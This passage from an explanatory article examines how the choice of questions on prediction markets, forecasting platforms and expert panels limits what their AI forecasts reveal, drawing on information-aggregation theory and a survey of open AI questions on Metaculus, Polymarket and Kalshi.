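# How the choice of questions shapes what forecasting systems about AI can reveal

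## What a forecasting system is and what its questions do

A forecasting system gathers many people's judgements about future events and turns them into probabilities. Prediction markets do this through trading, forecasting platforms ask their users directly for probabilities, and expert panels survey specialists. All of them now produce forecasts about AI, such as when the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can do) will arrive, how many working hours AI will assist, and how likely humans are to be extinct five years after AGI. Somebody wrote the question behind each forecast, and the choice of questions affects what people can learn from the results.

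### From a price to a probability

The basic contract in a prediction market, which theoretical papers call a security, pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone who thinks the event is 70% likely expects the contract to return 70 cents on average, and so has reason to buy at 60 cents and to sell at 80. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it until the two balance. That is why people read a price of 62 cents as a 62% chance.

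The price settles at some kind of average of the traders' beliefs. In 2004 the economist Charles Manski objected that nobody had shown why a price should equal a probability, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) replied with a model in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*. Suppose each trader maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, so an extra dollar matters less the richer the trader is. A trader with wealth y who gives the event probability q and faces a price p then buys y(q − p) / (p(1 − p)) contracts, or sells if the number is negative. Purchases must equal sales, so if wealth is unrelated to belief, the differences q − p must average zero, and p is the mean belief. Three equally rich traders who believe 50%, 60% and 85% settle on 65 cents. If the most confident has twice as much money as each of the others, the price is 70 cents, because the market weights beliefs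 by wealth.

Manski assumed traders who do not mind risk and stake everything they have. At a price of 33 cents, a buyer with a dollar can buy three contracts, but a seller with a dollar can sell only about one and a half, because each sale requires putting up 67 cents. The market therefore balances when sellers outnumber buyers two to one. The price then shows only that a third of the traders think the event more likely than 33%, and their mean belief could be far from that figure. Wolfers and Zitzewitz treat this as the extreme case. Their calculated prices mostly stay within a percentage point of the mean belief when traders are ordinarily cautious about risk and disagree moderately. The gap grows when opinions spread out and when the price nears 0 or 1.

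In practice, prices match probabilities less closely than in theory. The usual test is calibration, which means that about 70% of the contracts trading at 70 cents should pay out. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, ran that test on 353 million trades from the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket. Prices in political markets were too close to 50 cents, so a contract at 70 cents a week before settlement corresponded to a chance of about 83%. Contracts on unlikely outcomes tend to be overpriced. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, found that purchases below ten cents on Polymarket lost about 19 cents on the dollar, although the estimate is imprecise and becomes a 4% gain if related contracts are grouped and each group counts equally. Neither study provides much evidence about AI contracts. Le has no technology category, and Cardozo and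 Rivero-Wildemauwe's results for Polymarket's "Tech" category depend on how they weight the purchases. Until someone measures calibration for AI contracts, the difference between 3 cents and 6 cents on an unlikely AI outcome probably means very little.

### Paying for honesty without a market

Metaculus, an online platform with thousands of forecasters, has no contracts. Its users enter a probability and can revise it until the question closes. Without contracts, the platform needs another way to reward honest forecasts, so it uses a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number.

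A *proper* scoring rule is one under which a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting what he or she actually believes. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that is not proper because it awards the forecaster the probability he or she put on the outcome that happened. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points for reporting 70%, but 0.70 points for reporting 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

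The Brier score is proper. It takes the gap between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and squares it. Low scores are good. Take a forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance that some AI system will pass a given test by the end of next year:

- Reporting 70% scores 0.09 if the system passes and 0.49 if it fails, so the expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.
- Reporting 90% scores 0.01 or 0.81, for an expected 0.25.
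- Reporting 50% scores 0.25 either way.

A person who believes an event has probability q and reports r expects a Brier score of q(1 − q) + (r − q)². The first term reflects uncertainty that no report can remove. The second is a penalty that is zero only when r equals q. The combined forecasts of the Metaculus community averaged 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021, whereas answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

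Metaculus bases its scores on a different proper rule, the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. This rule penalizes overconfidence heavily. By Metaculus' figures, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if right and loses 2.3 if wrong. To keep the penalties finite, the platform accepts only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9% on yes/no questions, so a forecaster who thinks a catastrophe has a one in ten thousand chance of happening cannot enter that probability.

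### One number from many people

A market combines opinions through its price. Metaculus computes a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. In its worked example, forecasts of 80% and 60% give a community figure of 70%, which drops to 60% when a third forecaster enters 20%. The figure would also be 60% if the third forecaster had entered 1%. The median is useful because one extreme forecast cannot move it far.

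One drawback of medians is that they may not add up to 100% across a set of related questions, even when each forecaster's probabilities do. Suppose three people forecast which of three companies will first reach some milestone, and their probabilities are 60/30/10, 10/60/30 and 30/10/60. The median for each company is 30%, so the medians add up to 90%. Metaculus does not force the figures in a group of questions to sum to 100%. Averages would preserve the total, and some panels switch to them when the outcomes are mutually exclusive.

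How forecasts are combined may matter less than who makes them. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) compares prediction markets with polls, which collect stated probabilities and combine them. It reports that the two were equally good at identifying elite forecasters, and that the best forecasters kept their advantage in both.

### Who answers, and for what

Anyone can sign up for Metaculus and propose a question, but moderators choose which ones to publish. Forecasters stake no money. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, they forecast for leaderboard rankings, medals, tournament prizes and, above all, the satisfaction of being right.

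Manifold's users choose its questions. *Prediction markets*, a textbook chapter, describes Manifold as a platform where people create their own markets on any topic.

Traders on Polymarket and Kalshi win or lose money. Polymarket runs on a blockchain and lets people trade under pseudonyms. Kalshi is an exchange supervised by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Gouker (2026) reported in *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings* that Kalshi handled about $142 billion of trading in the third quarter of 2026. About $68 billion of that involved parlays, bets that pay only if several predictions all come true.

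The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. The founding paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), describes 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. The survey also goes to 60 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and 1,400 members of the public. An expert who completes every survey earns $2,000 a year, and accurate forecasters can also win prizes. The institute mostly reports the median expert's answer. The panel is somewhat skewed because experts at leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues reweight the answers to correct for this and report that the results barely change.

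AI systems have also begun to forecast. In the comparisons collected in *AI forecasting in 2026*, bots do better than the general public and worse than the best human forecasters. Metaculus leaves bots out of its community figures by default.

### Events, and how they go together

The *event space* of a forecasting system is the set of outcomes, and combinations of outcomes, on which people can bet or state a probability. An outcome enters that space when someone writes a question about it with *resolution criteria*, the written rules for how the question is settled and from which source. Metaculus compares these rules to a legal contract. A question can ask for the United States' score in 2050 in a named report on political freedom, but "When will the United States collapse?" is unsuitable because two careful readers could disagree afterwards about whether it had happened. If the rules turn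 out not to fit events, Metaculus *annuls* the question, which means it cancels the question and scores nobody.

In October 2026 Metaculus had two questions open about who would build the first AGI. Forecasters gave an 87% chance that the research group responsible would be part of a for-profit corporation, and an 11% chance that it would be part of a government project. Each figure is a *marginal probability*, the probability of one event taken alone. The two events could both happen, since a government could run its project through a private company. To know how likely forecasters think that is, we would need their *joint distribution*, which gives a probability to every combination of the events. The two figures are consistent with very different joint distributions, and the table shows the two extremes.

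| | No overlap between companies and government projects | Every government project runs through a company |
|---|---|---|
| Company and government project | 0% | 11% |
| Company only | 87% | 76% |
| Government project only | 11% | 0% |
| Neither | 2% | 13% |
| *Marginal: company* | 87% | 87% |
| *Marginal: government project* | 11% | 11% |
| *Conditional: company, given a government project* | 0% | 100% |

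The last row is a *conditional probability*, the probability of one event if another happens. It is the probability of both events divided by the probability of the event supposed to happen, which gives 0/11 in the left column and 11/11 in the right. Values between these extremes are also possible. If the two events were independent, so that learning about one didn't change the probability of the other, the chance of both would be the product of the marginals, about 9.6%. A government deciding whether to take over AGI development or contract it out would want to know which column forecasters have in mind, and it can't work that out from the 87% and the 11% alone.

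A forecasting system can use a *conditional question* to ask how one outcome depends on another. In the tenth LEAP survey, conducted in June and July 2026, the median expert forecast 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*). A single question about deaths in 2050 would not have shown that the forecast depended on AI. Parlays also put a price on a combination of events, but that price may not be an accurate probability. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) found that Kalshi parlays on separate sports games cost more than the product of the individual prices, with a markup that grew with the number of games.

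### What the questions leave out

When no question asks how two events are related, readers tend to infer the relationship themselves, and this can quickly lead to mistakes. In October 2026, Metaculus's median date was 3 September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and 8 November 2030 for the first general AI. Another question asked how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligent AI would arrive, and its median was 28.1 months. Adding that to the September date puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before general AI. The forecasters did not necessarily contradict themselves, because medians do not add up the way single dates do, and only 357 people answered the question about the gap, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. These figures therefore do not show whether the forecasters expect superintelligence or general AI first.

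More accurate forecasts would not help. Even if the 87% and the 11% are exactly right, a forecaster who believes the left column of the table and one who believes the right column enter the same two numbers, so every scoring rule gives them the same score whatever happens. The forecaster who understands the connection between companies and government projects gets no credit for it and has nowhere to record it, and a trader who understands it has no contract to buy.

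A forecasting system gives no probability, not even a marginal one, for an event that none of its questions cover. A good track record is no evidence about such an event, because calibration counts only the questions that somebody asked. The gaps are also not random, because markets tend to grow up around subjects that people enjoy betting on, such as sports and elections, and because market designers substitute something easier when an important outcome is hard to write into a contract, as *Prediction markets* notes. Of the $23.67 billion in Polymarket purchases that Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe analysed, from November 2022 to March 2026, about 1% went to the whole "Tech" category and 37% went to sports.

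## What a set of questions can reveal in principle

### How much single probabilities leave open

Suppose forecasters give event A a 30% chance and event B a 20% chance, and nobody asks about the two together. The chance of both is at most 20%, because it can't exceed the chance of B. It could also be zero, because A and B could be mutually exclusive. Dividing by 30% shows that the probability of B given A could be anywhere from 0 to 67%.

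P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1, or zero if that is negative. These limits help much more when both events are likely than when both are unlikely. If A has a probability of 90% and B 80%, the chance of both is between 70% and 80%. If A has a probability of 3% and B 2%, the chance of both is between 0 and 2%, but the probability of B given A can be anything from 0 to 67%. Many of the AI outcomes that people fear most get low probabilities, and separate forecasts of these outcomes reveal almost nothing about whether one disaster would make another more likely.

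The number of probabilities needed to specify the joint distribution grows much faster than the number of questions. Ten yes/no questions can resolve in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different ways. Because the probabilities of these outcomes add up to 100%, specifying the joint distribution takes 1,023 numbers. Forecasts on the ten questions provide only ten, and adding a question about each of the 45 pairs brings the total to 55. For twenty questions, the joint distribution takes 1,048,575 numbers.

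Most of those numbers would interest nobody, and a reader who assumes that most of the events are unrelated needs far fewer. But that assumption comes from the reader, not the forecasters, unless the forecasters can bet directly on combinations of events.

### When a price misses what traders know

The limits above take each forecast as given. A market price can also leave out something traders know about the event it forecasts, and asking about something else may fix this. *Designing Informative Securities* (Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan, 2012) shows this with an example adapted from the economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis.

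A market offers one contract, which pays $1 if a certain candidate wins the US presidential election. One of its two traders lives in Iowa, which votes early in the nomination contest, and knows whether the candidate will win there. The other, an analyst in Washington, doesn't know the Iowa result but knows whether winning Iowa would lead the candidate to win or lose the presidency. Losing Iowa would have the opposite effect. Before the traders learned any of this, the four combinations of Iowa and presidential results were equally likely.

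Suppose the candidate will win both Iowa and the presidency. The Iowan knows about the Iowa win but considers the candidate equally likely to win or lose the presidency, so the contract looks worth 50 cents. It would have looked worth the same if the Iowan had known of a loss in Iowa. The analyst knows that the two results will match but considers two wins and two losses equally likely, and so also values the contract at 50 cents. The price opens at 50 cents, and neither trader has a reason to move it. Neither can learn anything from the other's inaction, because each would have been just as inactive with the opposite information. The price never moves from 50 cents, even though together they know that the candidate will win the presidency.

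The organiser could add a second contract that pays $1 if the candidate wins Iowa. The Iowan would buy it until its price was close to $1. The analyst would see this, work out that the candidate will win the presidency, and buy the election contract until its price was also close to $1. An organiser who cares only about the presidency would therefore get the right answer by asking about Iowa too.

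The same thing could happen with AI. In an invented example, a contract pays $1 if a laboratory releases its next model before July. An outside tester knows whether the model scored high on a test of dangerous capabilities. A board member hasn't seen the score but knows how the laboratory will respond to it. The laboratory may rush out a high-scoring model to beat a rival and hold back a low-scoring one for more training. Or it may hold back a high-scoring model for safety checks and release a low-scoring one on schedule. If both policies and both scores were equally likely at the outset, the tester and the board member each value the contract at 50 cents, so its price reveals nothing they know. Also trading a contract on the test score would reveal it.

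This deadlock depends on the odds being exactly balanced. If everyone had thought the laboratory 60% likely to rush, a tester who saw a high score would value the contract at 60 cents, and one who saw a low score would value it at 40 cents. The board member could infer the score from the price and would then move the price to $1 or $0. At 51%, the tester's knowledge would move the price by only one cent, and the board member would have to distinguish that change from ordinary price fluctuations. Nearly balanced odds are therefore probably almost as bad in practice.

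The problem doesn't depend on money either. If the tester and the board member posted probabilities on a platform such as Metaculus and watched each other's forecasts, both would keep posting 50%. On an expert panel such as LEAP, where people answer separately, extra questions help less than they do in a market. Suppose the panel asks for the chance of a high score, the chance of release after a high score and the chance of release after a low score. The tester is sure of the score and answers 50% to the other two questions, while the board member is sure of the policy and answers 50% on the score. If the policy is to rush and the score is in fact high, averaging their answers gives a 75% chance of a high score, a 75% chance of release after a high score and a 25% chance of release after a low score, which combine into a 62.5% chance of release. The true answer is 100%, but a reader could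 work that out from the replies only by knowing whom to believe on each question.

### Which contracts let traders pool their knowledge

Chen and colleagues split the organiser's goal into two requirements. One is that the set of contracts be *separable*, meaning that the traders can never all agree on its prices until the prices reflect everything they know between them. More exactly, a set fails if, for some starting probabilities, all the traders expect the same payoffs given what each has learned, but would expect different ones if they pooled their knowledge. The election contract fails by itself, because the two traders can agree on 50 cents when the right value is $1. It passes together with the Iowa contract, because the Iowan always knows what that contract is worth. The traders can therefore agree on the Iowa contract's price only once the analyst also knows the Iowa result, and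 the analyst then knows everything the two know between them.

Whether a set is separable depends on who knows what, which Chen and colleagues call the traders' *signal structure*. It also depends on the whole set of contracts. Chen and colleagues construct a case with six possible outcomes and two contracts. If the market offers either contract alone, its price can settle without reflecting all the traders' information, but this can't happen if the market offers both.

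A separable set may still be useless to the organiser. A contract that pays $1 whatever happens always has the right price, but nobody learns anything from it. So Chen and colleagues also require the set to be *distinguishing*: once the prices reflect the pooled knowledge, they must determine the probability of the event the organiser cares about. A contract on whether any company will announce AGI by 2030 may reach an accurate price of 40 cents without determining the probability that a particular company will do so. A set that is both separable and distinguishing is *informative* about the event.

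Traders who are few, self-interested and able to move the price might hide what they know, or mislead the others for a while and profit later. *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) proves that if the contract is separable, the price still approaches its correct value in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no trader could do better by changing strategy. If the contract is not separable, for some starting beliefs there is an equilibrium in which the price does not approach its correct value.

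One of his two models is a market run by a program that always quotes a price. A trader replaces the current forecast with a new one and later receives the amount by which the score improved, or pays the amount by which it worsened. Under the Brier score, someone who moves a forecast from 50% to 80% gains 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21 if the event happens and loses 0.64 − 0.25 = 0.39 if it doesn't.

Suppose an outsider to this market sees only the forecasts and knows the traders' strategies. As trading goes on, the outsider's beliefs must settle, because rational beliefs can't keep swinging by large amounts forever. If they settle while the outsider still considers two outcomes possible in which the contract pays different amounts, separability guarantees that at least one trader has private information that makes the price look wrong. That trader can expect a profit that doesn't shrink as the market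 nears its close. A profit-maximising trader would take it, and the price would move. So the beliefs can settle only when the price is right.

Ostrovsky also showed that some common contracts are separable whatever the starting beliefs. They include contracts whose payoff is a sum of the traders' signals, such as a total that each trader knows part of, and contracts on the highest, lowest or median signal. He added that for nearly all starting beliefs, even a contract that isn't separable reaches the right price in this kind of market, as long as the traders don't randomise their strategies. He left open whether that holds when they do.

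*Computation in a Distributed Information Market* (Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues, 2005) gives a fairly simple test for yes/no contracts. In its model, each trader knows one yes/no fact. In every round the traders honestly bid what they think the contract is worth, the market announces the average, and they revise their estimates. Feigenbaum and colleagues proved that the price is certain to reach the truth, for any shared starting beliefs, exactly when the contract is a weighted threshold function. This means that each fact can be given a weight so that the contract pays if the weights of the true facts add up to at least a fixed level. "At least three of these five companies will sign the agreement" passes if each trader knows about one company. The Iowa contract fails because the effect of winning Iowa can be good or bad, depending on what the analyst knows, and no fixed weight can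 represent that.

A contract can also fail when every fact always pushes in the same direction. Take another invented case. A contract pays $1 if either of two companies starts a training run of a certain size, and a company needs both chips and electricity to do it. Four traders each know one fact: whether company 1 has the chips, whether it has the electricity, and the same for company 2. Suppose four situations are equally likely:

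- company 1 has both and company 2 has neither;
- company 2 has both and company 1 has neither;
- both companies have chips and no electricity;
- both companies have electricity and no chips.

The contract pays in the first two cases. A trader who knows whether company 1 has chips is left with one case where the contract pays and one where it doesn't. The same is true for the other three facts, so everyone bids 50 cents in every round. Adding a contract on whether company 1 has chips lets bids move away from 50 cents. Questions of the form "will anyone manage to do X?" are common in AI forecasting, and they often have this structure because several actors each need several ingredients.

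The averaging model also limits how long pooling can take. With n traders who hold one fact each, a contract that passes the test needs at most n rounds, and Feigenbaum and colleagues found a contract and starting beliefs that need n/2. In a market with little trading, a price can still be wrong because the traders haven't finished learning from one another.

### What a guarantee costs

The examples so far use a known list of traders and facts. A market designer rarely has such a list, and might want a set of contracts that is informative whatever the signal structure turns out to be. Chen and colleagues call such a set *always informative*, and they proved that only a complete market is always informative about every event. A *complete market* has contracts varied enough for their prices to determine the whole joint distribution, usually one contract for each possible combination of outcomes.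 Ten yes/no questions would take 1,024 contracts, one of which is redundant because the prices must add up to $1. The states can vote in more than 2⁵⁰ ways in a US presidential election, which is over a quadrillion.

An organiser who cares about only one event may still need many contracts. Let |E| be the number of combinations in which the event happens and |not E| the number in which it doesn't. Chen and colleagues proved that an always informative set needs at least min(|E|, |not E|) − 1 contracts, none of which duplicates a mixture of the others. If the event is a yes answer to the first of the ten questions, it happens in 512 combinations and doesn't happen in the other 512, so an always informative set needs at least 511 contracts.

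The proof generalizes the Iowa example. With too few contracts, there are two different probability distributions over the combinations in which E happens that imply identical prices for each contract. The same is true of the combinations in which E doesn't happen. These four distributions take the place of the four outcomes in the Iowa example. One trader's information narrows the possibilities to one distribution with E and one without, and the other trader's information pairs the distributions differently. Each trader then expects the same prices whatever they have learned, so neither trades, even though their combined information shows whether E will happen.

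The formula gives only a minimum number of contracts. For the presidential election in the Iowa example, that minimum is one, but the obvious single contract fails. Ostrovsky showed that a contract paying in exactly one outcome is always separable. A contract on a very specific scenario can therefore pool traders' knowledge more reliably than one on a broad question, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe, which can come true in thousands of ways. This holds only when the outcomes are described finely enough to include everything the traders know. The result also doesn't account for fees and markups, which are high on the combined sports bets that Moshrefi studied.

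If the designer knows the signal structure, one contract is enough instead of hundreds. Chen and colleagues assign a different power of ten to every signal that any trader might receive, and the contract pays the sum for the signals that traders do receive. In the Iowa example, a win in Iowa could count for $1, a loss there for $10, matching results for $100 and differing results for $1,000. The contract would then pay a different amount for each outcome.

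| Outcome | Election contract | Iowa contract | Coded contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins Iowa and the presidency | $1 | $1 | $101 |
| Loses Iowa, wins the presidency | $1 | $0 | $1,010 |
| Wins Iowa, loses the presidency | $0 | $1 | $1,001 |
| Loses both | $0 | $0 | $110 |

An Iowan who knows of a win there expects the contract to pay $551, the average of $101 and $1,001. After a loss, the Iowan would expect $560. The analyst can infer the Iowa result from this difference and then moves the price to the exact value, from which anyone with the table can read off the outcome. This works only if the traders' pooled signals identify the outcome, and few people would want to trade such a contract. Its practical value is to show that the number of contracts isn't what limits a market, since someone who knows enough about what each trader knows can choose a single contract that reveals as much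 as a thousand.

A more realistic designer has a list of ordinary yes/no questions and wants the smallest selection that is informative about the events of interest. Chen and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard: nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one. It is hard even with a single trader who knows everything, because it is then the well-known problem of choosing the fewest lists that together cover every item. Forty candidate questions allow about a trillion selections. But the result applies only to finding the exact minimum in the worst case, and an organiser can accept a few extra questions. The more serious obstacle is that the calculation requires the signal structure as an input. In practice, an organiser would have to guess who is likely to know something about the outcome and what each of them knows.

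### When traders can buy information

In these results the traders' knowledge is fixed. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2024) models a market where traders can buy extra information before each trade. A purchase can break a deadlock like the one in Iowa, because a trader who learns something new moves the price everyone had agreed on, and the others can learn from the change. Cheap information should therefore reduce the need for carefully designed contracts.

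Galanis and Mikhalishchev proved that if information is cheap enough, a contract that pays a different amount in every possible outcome will reach the right price, whoever trades it and whatever they know. But if a yes/no contract pays in at least two outcomes and doesn't pay in at least two others, then for some signal structure and some starting beliefs its price will never reach the right value, however cheap the information is, as long as it isn't free.

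Traders don't bother to check something they are nearly sure of. Suppose they all agree that a contract is worth 98 cents. Under the Brier score, finding out the truth would improve a trader's score by 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02, on average. At 99.8 cents the improvement is about 0.002. Whatever it costs to find out, nobody will pay once the price is close enough to $1, so if the contract is in fact worthless, nobody learns it. The same is true close to zero, where contracts on AI catastrophes are likely to trade. A very low price may mean that traders investigated and found little risk, or that investigating wasn't worth the cost.

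A question about a quantity or a date divides outcomes into more groups than a yes/no question does, so it should do better by this standard. The guarantee probably still wouldn't apply in full, because two outcomes with the same date for AGI may differ in something else that traders know, such as which company built it.

Galanis and Mikhalishchev also compare a market with a poll in which everyone buys information and answers once, and the organiser averages the answers. In their worked example, the two are equally accurate while information is expensive. Once the cost falls below a certain level, one trader starts buying information, the other learns from that trader's price, and the market jumps to perfect accuracy. The poll improves only gradually, because respondents have to pay for everything they learn. On these assumptions, an expert panel benefits less than a market from cheaper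 research, unless its members can see one another's answers and revise their own.

### How real traders differ from the theory

The theorems rest on strong assumptions. The traders share a common prior, so they start with the same probabilities and disagree only because they have learned different things. They know the signal structure. They are Bayesian and update correctly on other people's trades as well as their own information. They are indifferent to risk and can trade repeatedly. Ostrovsky's models have infinitely many trading rounds, though he has weaker results for finite numbers.

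The common prior is the hardest of these assumptions to accept for AI. People who forecast when AGI will arrive have read much of the same public evidence and still disagree, which suggests they started from different beliefs. They may not have started with precise probabilities at all. *Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity* (Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis, 2024) studies traders who hold a range of probabilities and act on the worst case.

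One example is a contract that pays $1 if Britain votes to leave the European Union. The possible outcomes are leave, remain, and a cancelled referendum. One trader knows whether the referendum will be cancelled, and the other knows whether the result will be remain. Suppose the truth is leave and the price opens at zero. With precise beliefs, the first trader raises the price, the second concludes that there will be a vote, and the price goes to $1. But if the first trader's range of beliefs includes a zero chance of leave, a cautious trader lets the price stay at zero. The price would also stay at zero if the truth were remain or cancellation, so the second trader learns nothing. This contract is separable, and with any other opening price the traders would have found the answer.

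Galanis and colleagues then tested the theory with people trading in sequence in laboratory prediction markets. Separable contracts pooled information significantly worse when traders' beliefs were imprecise, and the opening price affected the result. Contracts that met a stricter condition, strong separability, did about equally well with precise and imprecise beliefs. But Galanis and colleagues also proved that no contract meets this condition for every signal structure. So for unprecedented events, even complete markets are not guaranteed to pool traders' information, and the opening price can affect the result.

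Traders also have trouble with the reasoning. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, ran 4,076 small markets in which three language models traded one contract. Every contract was separable, so fully rational traders should have found the right answer in every market. In the two easiest set-ups, the median market gave the correct outcome a probability close to 100%. The figure was 73% in a harder set-up, where each model had to work out what both of the others knew, and 50%, or chance level, in the hardest.

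The hardest set-up shows how much reasoning the theory requires of people. The contract paid if exactly two of three yes/no facts were true, and each trader knew two of the facts but not the third. In reality all three were true. The first trader, who had seen two true facts, should have moved the price to 50 cents, and the second should have left it there. The third should then have inferred from the unchanged price that their own missing fact was true, because the second would have moved the price if it had been false. That would make all three facts true and the contract worthless. Models released by April 2026 did better than older ones on the three easier tasks but not on this one, where they were less often confidently wrong and more often close to 50%. Newer models may manage it. Letting the models post public comments didn't make the markets significantly more accurate, even though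 one honest comment from each trader would have solved the problem. In almost all markets, the models left some of their private reasoning out of their comments.

Experiments with people have given similar results. Galanis reports that in a study by Plott and Sunder (1988), markets pooled the traders' information when they offered a contract for each possible outcome, but failed to do so in some other settings. This is the closest these experiments come to testing the Iowa failure, and the result agrees with the theory. He also cites an analysis by Page and Siemroth (2021) of 664 experimental markets, in which prices reflected almost all of the public information but less than half of the private information.

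Real prediction markets offer a few simple contracts and often forecast well, which might seem to conflict with all of this. Galanis and colleagues cite a comparison with 964 polls, in which the Iowa Electronic Markets were closer to the result of US presidential elections 74% of the time. At Google, Ford and a third company, internal markets beat expert forecasts by up to 25% in mean squared error, the same measure as the Brier score.

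Chen and colleagues see no conflict, because their theorems concern whether a market reveals *all* of its traders' private information. A price that reflects only part of that information can still be better than a poll. They expect better-designed contracts to reveal more of it, and they left the theory of partly informative markets for later work. Elections may also make simple contracts look better than they are, since polls and news supply so much public information that traders can forecast well without pooling much of what they know privately. When a few laboratories and government offices hold the important facts, as they often do with AI, the information missing from the price could matter much more.

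## What existing platforms ask about AI and what they leave out

Anyone planning new AI questions should first list the ones already open. For each, it helps to note what it asks, when and by which source it will be resolved, and how many people or dollars are behind the forecast. The list will show which outcomes no question covers and which forecasts rest on very few people's opinions.

### The questions now open

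Metaculus shows how many people have answered each question. In late October 2026, a Metaculus list of AGI questions included 20 open questions about AI.

| What the question asks | Open questions | Forecasters per question |
|---|---|---|
| When something will happen, or how long after something else | 4 | 91 to about 1,900 |
| The highest score on a benchmark (a standard test of AI systems) | 1 | 755 |
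| Who will build the first AGI | 3 | 97 to 129 |
| Whether people will upload a human mind before AGI arrives | 1 | 92 |
| What the world will be like five years after AGI | 11 | 14 to 168 |

More than half of these questions are about the world after AGI, but the median question in that group has only 35 forecasters. Only 28 people forecast what share of the US population will have jobs five years after AGI, and their median was 39.7%, about a third below recent levels. The median forecast for world GDP per person was $25,700 if only biological humans count and $23,800 if digital humans count too. Those questions had 18 and 17 forecasters, so a couple of new answers could shift either figure. Extinction is the only catastrophe on the list, which has no question about an AI-assisted attack, a serious accident or a loss of control that people survive.

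Much of the AI betting on Polymarket and Kalshi is about rankings. Writing in the magazine Asterisk (2026), a former chief technology officer of Metaculus reviewed both exchanges from January 2024 to early March 2026 and found dozens of AI markets, with about $25 million traded on which laboratory would have the top model on a given date. Markets on risks such as wars, epidemics and bank failures drew $3.8 billion.

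Polymarket runs a monthly market on which company has the best AI model. In mid-October 2026 its prices implied a 70% chance for Google, 23% for Anthropic and less than 1% for OpenAI (吳, *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*, 2026). Kalshi has nine contracts on which company will lead the coding ranking of LiveBench, a public leaderboard, at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December 2026. If a company without a contract wins, all nine pay nothing (商傳媒, *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧*, 2026). In August the fifth-placed model came from Abacus.AI, which has no contract, and a panel of eight forecasters put the chance of an unlisted winner at 9.5%. A trader who agrees with the panel cannot buy a single contract on that outcome and would have to bet against each listed company separately.

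Other markets are about company events. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* covers the company's value when it first sells shares to the public, and had $319,365 of trading by November 2026. The page showed a 7% chance of a value between $2 trillion and $2.25 trillion. Buying that contract cost 11.1 cents, and betting against it cost 96.8 cents, which is equivalent to selling it for 3.2 cents. The 7% is only the midpoint between 3.2 and 11.1 cents, and the traders' actual opinion could be anywhere in that range.

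Trading can be even thinner when settlement is months away. About five months before the end of 2026, Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December*, a market tracker page, showed $1,400 of trading on Google having the best model at year's end, $194 on OpenAI and none on DeepSeek. An entry called "Company B" was priced at 50 cents but had no trades, so its apparent 50% chance did not reflect anyone's forecast.

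Questions about AI laws compete for traders' attention with better-known political questions. Asterisk counts 1,710 markets on policy outcomes, with $1.42 billion of trading. Nearly half of that was on three subjects: a US government shutdown, a possible nominee to chair the Federal Reserve, and a ban on TikTok. Manifold probably has the widest range of AI questions because its users write their own, but they trade with play money, so its volumes aren't comparable to those of the other exchanges.

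### Who and what selects the questions

An exchange that charges fees on trades earns more when a market is busy, whether or not its subject is important, which strengthens the incentive to offer entertaining subjects. TickFoundry's *The midterms are 3% of Polymarket* (2026) reports that US election markets made up 77% of Polymarket's volume in the last month before the 2024 election, almost all of it on the presidential race. Before the 2026 midterms, when control of Congress was at stake, the share was 3.4%. Polymarket's total volume grew by 23% that month, mostly because of sports.

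Questions about leaderboards suit an exchange because anyone can look up the answer at a set time, and traders soon get their money back. But a question that is easy to settle may not be very useful. Kalshi's weekly "Best AIs this week?" markets rely on Arena, which ranks models by people's votes instead of their scores on tasks. Asterisk argues that experts don't find this ranking credible, and that weekly forecasts look too short a time ahead to help a firm choose a supplier or a policymaker choose a regulation.

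A catchy title can make a contract look broader than it is. In October 2026, Polymarket traders gave a 6% chance that the "AI bubble" would burst by the end of the year. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) interpreted this as a 94% chance that the boom in AI investments would last through December. But the 94% also includes the chance of a fall in AI shares too small or slow to meet the contract's definition of a burst.

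In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere complains that AI questions have aimed at a general understanding of the field and haven't been tied to decisions. His examples from a Metaculus tournament include how many papers on language processing researchers will post by 2030 and how much computing power a dollar will buy. He would also ask whether a particular line of safety research will succeed, or whether funders will renew their grants to safety organisations. He admits that these might be worse forecasting questions, and they probably would be, since success in research is much harder to define than a count of papers.

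### What US law keeps off the exchanges

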